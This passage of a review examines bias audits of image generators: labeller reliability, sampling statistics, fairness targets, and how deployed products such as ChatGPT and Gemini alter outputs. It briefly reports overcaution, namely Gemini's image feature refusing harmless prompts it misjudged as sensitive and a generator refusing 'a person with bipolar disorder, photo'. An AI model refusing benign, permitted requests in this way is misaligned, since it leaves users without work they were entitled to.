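Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each person and Gemini, so Gemini agreed with the people nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The images were ID-style portraits with one face looking at the camera, which are easier to label than a figure in a busy street.

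Agreement was below average for the Hispanic category, at 0.463 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. When raters disagreed about whether someone was Hispanic, the other label was White in 59% of cases and Asian in 33%. Gemini chose Hispanic more often than either human rater did, so the audit probably reports too many Hispanic people and too few White people. Mucher and colleagues warn that this also affects their overall comparison with census figures.

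Kolli and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label their images. They tested it on images generated from prompts that named a property, such as "a photo of a male bartender", and it gave the expected answer 90.2% of the time. Some of the errors may have come from the image models, which don't always follow the prompt.

A more serious weakness of the test is that the researchers chose the properties that were already most common for each occupation. If GPT-5-mini sometimes infers a person's gender from their job, it would still do well on male bartenders, and only prompts that go against the pattern would reveal the problem. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that the model's associations with occupations could affect its answers. Their second test is better evidence. Three people reviewed 1,200 images from the main experiment, and agreement (kappa) between their consensus and GPT-5-mini was 0.822,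 compared with about 0.91 between the reviewers.

Changing the model that judges the images can still reverse a result. In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) planted 17 biases in Stable Diffusion 2 and tried several ways of removing them, including an existing method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE). Three vision-language models then counted how often each planted attribute still appeared. The table shows some of their counts after UCE, as percentages of images.

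| Planted bias | Qwen-2.5-VL | LLaMA-3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 55.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Race | 95.0 | 96.7 | 1.7 |
| Red glasses | 91.7 | 6.7 | 83.3 |
| Nike T-shirt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini's results show that UCE almost eliminated the race bias and left the gender bias in place, while LLaMA's show the opposite. Before UCE was applied, the three judges agreed closely, with figures between 85% and 100% for both biases. Cai and colleagues also asked people to judge the images, but they compare people and models only on the average of all 17 biases, which doesn't show which model was right about race. Gaps of 90 points are too large to come from ordinary mistakes about faces. The judges may have interpreted the question differently, which an auditor could check by reading a few dozen answers.

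### When two methods disagree

Whole audits can also disagree. Abdel Magid and colleagues repeated two earlier studies of gender and profession with their own method. They found 28.4% women, close to the 31.1% reported in *Stable Bias*, but 19.6% where the original Try Before You Bias study had reported 31.6%.

They suggest that the wording of the prompts is the likely reason. The prompts used phrases such as "that looks like a" before the profession, and many of the images had no detectable person. They asked a VQA model "What is this person's gender?" about every image, including the empty ones. If 38% of the images were empty, the VQA model always answered "man" for those, and 31.6% of the people in the other images were women, that would explain the entire gap. This is only a possible explanation, because the researchers don't report how many images were empty. They also left out a large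 set of prompts without professions that the original study had included. Checking whether each image contains a person before asking about gender would remove one of these uncertainties.

D'Incà and colleagues compared OpenBias's gender results for 36 professions with those that UCE's developers had published. Both sets of results use a scale from 0 (equal numbers of men and women) to 1 (only one gender).

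| Profession | OpenBias | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Nurse | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Counselor | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Doctor | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Cook | 0.00 | 0.82 |

The average difference across all 36 professions was 0.20, which D'Incà and colleagues describe as high alignment. That seems generous, since the correlation between the two methods' scores, calculated from the full list, is about 0.61. The methods agree on strongly skewed jobs such as nurse and sheriff, but OpenBias found a perfectly even split among cooks, while the earlier results imply that 91% were of one gender. Different prompts or settings could explain part of the disagreement. Like the severity score, this scale ignores the direction of the bias.

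Cai and colleagues report the most unfavourable comparison for OpenBias. On their planted biases, OpenBias detected 31.1% and AutoDebias 91.6%. There are several reasons not to take these numbers at face value:

- The team that built AutoDebias also built the benchmark.
- The biases appear only with unusual combinations of words. "President" with "writing", for example, produces a bald man with a red tie. OpenBias was meant for biases that a model learns from ordinary data.
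- The 31.1% is an average over only two of the five categories, because OpenBias has no score for the other three. AutoDebias's average covers all five.
- AutoDebias examined several overlapping sets of images and kept the strongest result, which gave it more chances to succeed.

The direction of the result is still believable, because AutoDebias looks at the images before it suggests a bias and OpenBias doesn't.

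### Do people see the same biases?

D'Incà and colleagues also asked people to judge the images, showing them ten from one caption in each question. Participants chose the most common class and rated the strength of the bias from 0 to 10, and could also answer that there was no bias. The study covered 15 biases and 390 images, and 55 people gave 2,200 valid answers.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the severity score differed from the mean human rating by 0.15 on average. That difference is fairly small, since the score rises by 0.25 when a two-class split changes from 8–2 to 9–1. Agreement was especially high for train colour, vehicle type, and people's age, gender and emotion, which supports the finding about yellow trains. The direction of the bias was less reliable, since OpenBias and the participants agreed on it in only 67% of cases.

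D'Incà and colleagues point out that people's ideas of bias are subjective, so the 67% doesn't mean that OpenBias was wrong in the other third. Some participants may also have seen no bias where OpenBias found a slight majority. *BAFIS* collected human ratings of images from five newer models, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL·E 3, and found that established bias metrics only partly matched those ratings. A metric can count men and women correctly and still miss what viewers object to, such as the way an image portrays someone.

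### How much could be chance?

Even perfect labels would leave the problem of small samples. If a model draws two classes equally often, the chance that ten images split 8–2 or worse is

2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 10.9%

where 45, 10 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get eight, nine or ten images of one particular class. With 20 images, the chance of an equally lopsided split (16–4 or worse) is about 1.2%, and with 30 it is about 0.1%.

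With 90 biases and 100 captions for each, OpenBias has 9,000 such sets of ten images. If every set had two equally likely classes, about 980 would split 8–2 or more unevenly by chance, including about 18 unanimous sets. Someone looking for striking captions to publish would therefore find many even if the model had no bias.

Pooling the captions reduces the margin of error, but by less than it would if the images were independent. A thousand independent images would give a margin of about 3 points. If all ten images from each caption showed the same class, the thousand images would amount to only 100 independent results, and the margin would be about 10 points. Kolli and colleagues account for this by resampling whole occupations instead of single images when they calculate the uncertainty of a pooled score.

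An overall score can also be stable when the results for individual prompts are not. *BiasIG* generates eight images per prompt but reports that its scores would vary by only about 1% with a single image. That is plausible for an average over thousands of prompts, but one image is almost no evidence of how a model usually draws a nurse.

Testing more links also produces more false alarms. If none of 1,000 links is real, tests at the 5% level will flag 50 of them on average. If 100 are real and the tests detect 80% of those, the auditor can expect 80 real findings and 45 false ones (5% of the other 900), so 36% of the findings would be false.

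The simplest remedy is to test the 125 findings again on new images. If the second test works as well as the first, 64 of the real findings and about two of the false ones will pass, which reduces the false share to about 3%. However, the two tests together miss 36 of the original 100 real links. Using new images helps filter out chance findings but not a classifier's consistent mistakes, so the second test should ideally also use a different classifier.

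Another remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of findings that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies

p-value in position k ≤ k × q / m

where m is the number of tests and q is the false share that the auditor will accept. Everything up to that position counts as a finding. With 1,000 tests and q = 10%, a single finding would need a p-value of 0.0001, while 50 findings would need p-values no higher than 0.005. The DISCO method does a similar job for a search that keeps adding new tests.

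Ten images per caption provide little evidence under these thresholds. Even if all ten agree, the p-value against an even split is about 0.002. In a search of 1,000 captions, the procedure would accept unanimous results only if at least 20 captions produced them. A large search therefore needs either more images per caption or a second round that concentrates on the best candidates.

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that nothing changed. Kolli and colleagues call a link between an occupation and a visual label "stable" if a test finds no difference at the 5% level when they reword the prompts or change the settings. They report that 93.3% of links were stable. But the average label appeared in only 1.2% of the images, and a change in something so rare is hard to detect. Camera properties appeared in 23.5% of images on average, and only 64.9% of the links involving them were stable.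 For their main results on context, the researchers also required a label's frequency to vary by no more than 5 percentage points, which is a better test of stability.

### Labelling a person who doesn't exist

It is unclear what a correct gender or race label would be for a generated person because, unlike with a photograph, there is no real person to ask. Abdel Magid and colleagues accept that such labels are "inherently inaccurate" but consider them useful because they reveal how a model represents different groups. Mucher and colleagues also say that race has no possible ground truth in these images, and they see the disagreement between their two raters as a sign that no classifier could be perfect.

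This is a reasonable defence if the labels describe how people look to viewers. Someone who asks for 20 pictures of lawyers and gets 20 people who look like white men has learned something about the model, regardless of how the imaginary lawyers would identify. But viewers' perceptions then become the standard, and these vary between cultures, so it matters who does the labelling. The ten annotators for *BiasIG* came from several ethnic backgrounds, while Mucher and colleagues relied on two members of their own team.

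D'Incà and colleagues tried to base the labels on self-identification. They took photographs of 827 people who had stated their own gender and ethnicity, and used CLIP to assign each generated image to the group whose average photograph it most resembled. LLaVA's labels matched these assignments in 97.9% of cases for gender and 77.6% for race. This is another comparison between two models, because only the people in the photographs chose their own labels.

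The choice of categories can also make a classifier look more accurate. *BiasIG* uses only two sexes because its developers don't think appearance can reliably show that someone is non-binary. They also exclude Hispanic people, whose appearance they consider too varied for a classifier to recognise without relying on stereotypes. Both reasons are sensible, but the 98.6% accuracy for race leaves out the category that gave Mucher and colleagues the most trouble. An audit with these categories also can't show whether a model rarely draws Hispanic people.

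Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories. Mucher and colleagues calculated it from the colour of the skin pixels, although lighting and shadows affect the result. Skin tone measurements can give a different impression from race labels. Of the three models in the study, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo produced images that were furthest from the US census by race but had the widest range of skin tones.

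### Equal shares for cakes and people

Even with accurate labels and large samples, someone has to decide what share of the images each category should have. OpenBias lists cake type as a bias alongside gender and race, and scores all three against equal shares. If a model draws 70% birthday cakes, 20% wedding cakes and 10% cheesecakes, its severity score is 0.27, almost the same as for eight men and two women. Many people would object to that gender imbalance, but few would want a model to draw equal numbers of each cake.

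D'Incà and colleagues reply that they follow earlier work and that definitions of fairness depend on the person. This explains where the standard came from but doesn't justify applying it to cakes. Smith and colleagues similarly complain that many automated audits treat equal shares as fair "without a well-justified target". Kolli and colleagues, who use the same score, add that a high value may simply reflect the actual makeup of an occupation.

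Other audits use population figures, which don't settle what a model should show either. *BiasIG* uses world population data and US employment statistics but describes them as practical proxies, not universal targets for fairness. Mucher and colleagues compare their images with the US census without recommending that models match it. They give the example of US lawyers, only 5% of whom are Black, and ask whether a model should show the profession as it is or as people might want it to become. They publish the differences for each group and let schools and other institutions decide.

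## What do the findings show about generators people use?

Most findings so far don't directly show what pupils would see if their school adopted an image generator. Researchers usually test a model on its own, often an old version of Stable Diffusion, using captions or template prompts. Pupils would type their own prompts into a deployed generator, which combines a model with other software.

Getting from a pattern inside a model to an effect on a pupil takes several inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

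| Inference | How it could fail | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| From activations to the model's images | The pattern may not affect anything visible | Counts of images from many new seeds |
| From captions to users' prompts | Users may ask for other things, or word them differently | Images from a random sample of real prompts |
| From the bare model to the product | Other software may change the prompt or block the image | The same prompts run through the product, and again after updates |
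| From the product's images to people | Viewers may not notice or absorb the pattern | Experiments with a control group |

The groups of food captions in h-space haven't got past the first step, because Zeng and colleagues didn't count images for them.

### What a product adds

ChatGPT's use of DALL·E 3 is the best-documented example of prompt rewriting. In its 2023 system card, OpenAI explains that GPT-4 turned a vague request into a more detailed prompt, and DALL·E 3 received only the new version. GPT-4 removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. It also specified more diverse people when the user hadn't described them, because the people in images from an early trial had been mostly white, young and female.

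Suppose the rewriter adds a gender to a share r of the prompts, and a share g of those additions say "woman". If m is the share of women the model draws when the prompt gives no gender, and the model follows the prompt when it does, then

women in the product's images = r × g + (1 − r) × m

Suppose a model draws women in 10% of its engineer images. If the rewriter adds a gender to 80% of the prompts and picks "woman" half the time, women appear in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% of the images users see. The model's association is as strong as before, and it still affects the images whenever the rewriter doesn't add a gender.

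Smith and colleagues call this kind of correction a superficial patch. That describes the model fairly, and it matters to anyone who builds software on the model without the rewriter. But a pupil who uses only the product sees the corrected images. The bigger limitation for open exploration is that a rewriter corrects only what its instructions cover. Instructions about gender and ethnicity would not change how often trains come out yellow, unless the rewriter happened to add a colour while filling in other details.

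Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. OpenAI found that early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. The company scored several set-ups on how closely the rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted. Tuned instructions alone scored 64.0, compared with 60.8 for untuned ones. Adding a second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, partly because a second rewrite would have made users wait longer.

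Safety filters also change the mix of images that users see. If a model generates equal numbers of beach pictures of women and men, and a filter wrongly blocks 20% of those of women and 5% of those of men, 46% of the pictures that reach users will show women. Some subjects may disappear completely. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which a generator refused the prompt "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" as a possible breach of its content policy. An audit of the model without its filter would have found images to analyse, perhaps stereotyped ones, but the product's user received none.

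In 2025, OpenAI moved image generation into its chat model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an autoregressive model, which builds its output piece by piece, instead of a diffusion model. It has no U-Net, so the h-space methods don't apply. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation*, the model can also use earlier text and images in the conversation. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a later "thinking mode" that can search the web and develop a basic prompt before it produces a picture. Two people who type the same words may therefore give the model quite different material, and an audit that starts a fresh conversation for every prompt tests only the case with no earlier text or images.

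### How Gemini overcorrected

Google's Gemini app shows that a product's images can differ greatly from what audits of bare models would predict. In February 2024, Google added a feature for generating images of people, then paused it about three weeks later after some of the images proved inaccurate or offensive.

Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that the feature ran on a model called Imagen 2, but that the Gemini app was a separate product from Google's underlying models. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the feature also began to refuse harmless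 prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

Audits had repeatedly found that image models draw too many white people, so a forecast for Gemini based on those audits would have got the direction of the bias wrong for prompts such as the US founding fathers. The usual metrics might also have missed the problem, because a severity score based on equal shares of each racial group would have rated a racially mixed picture of the founders as an improvement.

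Raghavan didn't explain whether the tuning changed users' prompts, the model's weights or both, and he gave no figures for how often it went wrong. His account is therefore good evidence that a product can reverse a model's tendency, but it doesn't show how often that happens. In a note to staff that Michigan Public (2024) quotes, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and tests.

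### What developers publish

The most detailed figures come from the 2025 addendum. OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 and the new GPT-4o image generator on prompts that don't specify people's appearance, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and generated 20 sets of results for each. The table shows the results for prompts about one person.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% |
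| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-4o shows less bias on all of the company's metrics. The scores do improve, but they rise with overall variety, so they can improve even when one group appears less often. The share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%, and in pictures of groups it fell from 13% to 4%.

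The results are also more skewed by gender than the overall figure of 21% women suggests. For 54% of the prompts, every image showed the same gender. OpenAI also reports entropy, on a scale where 1 is an even split. A 79–21 split has an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27, about the same as for a 95–5 split, probably because it averaged the entropy over separate prompts. In that case, many of the women come from a few prompts that produce mostly women, and the typical prompt is much less mixed than the total.

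Counting prompts with more than one gender is a lenient test, because a prompt passes with 19 men and one woman. A model that draws women only 5% of the time would produce at least one woman in a set of 20 images 64% of the time.

The two system cards appear to contradict each other. In 2023 OpenAI described DALL·E 3's default person as white, young and female, yet the 2025 test found 86% men. The 2023 description drew on what trial users had asked for, while the 2025 test used prompts like "a doctor", and the rewriting instructions had also changed. It is unclear how much each difference contributed, but anyone who relied on only one card would have got the wrong idea of which way DALL·E 3 leaned.

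OpenAI also tested for the kind of mistake Gemini made. It used prompts that call for people with specific attributes, such as "the founding fathers", and counted how often the people had them. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. Reporting these scores alongside the variety scores is a good idea, because a product could improve either one by making the other worse. However, OpenAI lists only a few of its prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

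OpenAI's 2026 system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no figures on who appears in the images.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports how often prompts designed to break the rules produced a forbidden image that the filters missed. The rate was 1.09% for the main model and 1.64% for the previous version. The test covers hateful images, but a generator that drew every doctor as a man could still get a perfect score, because those images break no rule.

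Google publishes less on this subject. According to Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), specialised teams evaluated "representation" before release, but the card gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), for the model known to users as Nano Banana 2, compares how much people liked images from different generators and describes the company's safety reviews, but doesn't cover who appears in the images. Both companies may well run such tests internally, but schools can't use unpublished results.

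### What outsiders can test

Several methods for open exploration need only prompts and images, so they can run through a product's interface. These include OpenBias, TIBET, Concept2Concept, Try Before You Bias, MineTheGap and CompCon. The h-space maps, RAIGen, BIASMAP, GradBias and Bias-Guided Prompt Search need access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on closed products.

Auditing a model through an interface measures what users get, but the auditor usually can't tell which layer caused a result. Comparing two routes to the same model can help. OpenAI warned, for example, that results from DALL·E 3 could differ between ChatGPT and the interface for programmers because the safeguards were different. Cost is another obstacle. At an assumed four cents an image, the 90,000 images in a full OpenBias run would cost $3,600, and a new version may arrive within months. OpenAI's cards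 for Images 2.0 and 2.5 are less than five months apart.

Recent outside audits have mostly used targeted probing. In November 2026, Mucher and colleagues published an audit of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, FLUX Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast. They borrowed its design from US anti-discrimination law, where courts accept neighbourhoods and surnames as indirect evidence of racial bias. Their prompts describe "a person who works as", "a person from" or "a person with the last name", followed by one of 50 occupations, 50 places or 50 surnames. Each model generated 100 images for each of the 150 prompts, for a total of 45,000 images.

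For each prompt, they compared the racial mix of the images with US census data, using the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |share in images − share in census|

If the census shares are 60% White, 20% Black, 10% Asian and 10% Hispanic, and the images are 80% White, 5% Black, 10% Asian and 5% Hispanic, the distance is ½ × (20 + 15 + 0 + 5) = 20 points, or 0.20. That is the share of images that would have to change category to match the census.

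| Model | Places | Occupations | Surnames | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 | 0.312 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 | 0.452 |

Chance explains little of this. With 100 images per prompt and the census shares in the example, a model that matched the census perfectly would still score about 0.06.

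The totals for FLUX and Imagen are almost identical, but Imagen showed lighter and more uniform skin tones. Its share of Black people also fell below the census share for every prompt where the census share exceeds 5%. Gemini, which labelled the images, classified the person as Black in only 172 of Imagen's images, about 1% if Imagen returned all 15,000. Stable Diffusion's distance is larger partly because it drew Asian people too often as chief executives and actors and too rarely as nail technicians. All three models came close to the census for surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim.

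The researchers also measured how similar the faces within each group were. In all three models, images classified as Black resembled one another more than images in other groups. This could mean the models draw Black people with less variety, but the result would be the same if the face-recognition software were worse at telling dark-skinned faces apart. For Imagen's darkest skin tones, the comparison uses only 40 images.

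Of the three models, only Imagen is closed, and the study used its cheapest version. The study also relied on ID-style portraits, which few users ask for and which leave out the settings and objects that open exploration is meant to find.

Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) covered far more products in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*. They generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems, nine of them from the consumer platforms of OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI. The prompts combined nationalities or ethnic groups, sexes and occupations, and never mentioned looks. They compared the generated faces with photographs of real people.

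In this study's rare direct comparison of research and commercial models, the results depended on whether software or people rated the images. On one automated measure of attractiveness, faces from the consumer platforms scored an average of 0.72 standard deviations higher than those in the photographs, about half the 1.49 gap for models that anyone can download. Newer versions also seemed to improve, with Midjourney's gap falling from 0.88 to 0.36 between versions 6 and 8. But when 550 people rated a sample of the images on a scale from 1 to 7, Midjourney's gap rose from 0.97 to 1.62 points. An OpenAI model had the largest gap, at 2.06 points.

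The racial pattern did carry over to the commercial systems. On both main automated measures, all 27 systems produced more attractive faces for "White" prompts than for "Black" or "Nigerian" prompts. The scoring software might favour white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also applied it to real photographs. On one measure, the gap in attractiveness scores between White and Black faces was 0.23 in photographs and 0.61 in generated images, which suggests that the generators add to any bias in the software.

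Neither audit sets a pass mark. Smith and colleagues, who surveyed research from 2022 to 2025, found that many audits name an ideal, such as equal shares, and measure the distance from it without stating how much is acceptable. They consider that reasonable for exploration, but not for a claim that a model is fair or ready to deploy. A school could set a limit before it tests a product, for example that women must make up at least 30% of the people shown in each profession, and allow for sampling error. Without such a limit, almost any reduction in a gap can be called a success.

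### Who has the real prompts?

Auditors need to know what people ask a product for, however good their methods are. The developers have that information. OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from its DALL·E 3 trial, and Google DeepMind chose some of its test prompts from popular uses of earlier models. Montti (2026) reports in *Google Discovers Unexpected Patterns In AI Image Generation* that Google has analysed millions of prompts for Nano Banana.

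Outside auditors have to rely on collections like DiffusionDB, whose prompts were written before people could converse with an image generator or ask it to edit a photograph. They can therefore show that a current product draws engineers mostly as men, but not how many of its users ask for an engineer.

### Do the images change people's judgements?

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people's social judgements changed after they saw images from Stable Diffusion. In a simpler experiment, 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw the answers of an AI system that called 65% of such sets sad. They believed the answers came from another person. The share of sets they called sad rose from 50.5% in the first round to 55.3% in the last. The judgements of another 50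 people didn't shift when they saw answers from real people, who called 55% of the sets sad.

Both groups believed they were seeing a person's answers, so the AI's stronger lean probably explains the difference. A shift of about five points is noticeable, but these participants saw explicit answers, while people looking at generated pictures have to infer a pattern.

Other experiments in the same paper suggest that people may not notice such an influence. In one, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, and saw estimates from several algorithms. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average. People's estimates drifted about 2 points in the same direction, and about 5 points in a longer follow-up with 50 people. Participants believed that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot found that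 the two had equally strong effects. However, judging dots is very different from judging people.

Alvero and colleagues studied a decision with clearer consequences by asking 570 US adults to evaluate applicants for a customer service job. Some saw applicants with AI-generated faces, while others saw ordinary or retouched photographs. All participants also rated the same set of candidates shown with photographs of real people. Those who had seen the AI faces rated these candidates as less trustworthy and less employable, and recommended fewer of them for interviews. Retouched photographs did not have this effect.

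The researchers had picked AI faces that people found especially attractive, so ordinary output might have a weaker effect. In the experiments on sad faces and moving dots, people's judgements moved towards the AI's, but here the images seem to have raised the standard against which people judged everyone else. Auditors who find a skew therefore need a separate experiment to predict even the direction of its effect on viewers.

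None of the studies discussed here tested whether the less familiar associations that open exploration finds, such as wheelchairs for disabled people or a dirt road for a Black child, change what viewers believe. Wheelchairs would be a practical first test, because researchers could ask people to estimate how many disabled people use one, before and after seeing the images, and compare the estimates with survey data.
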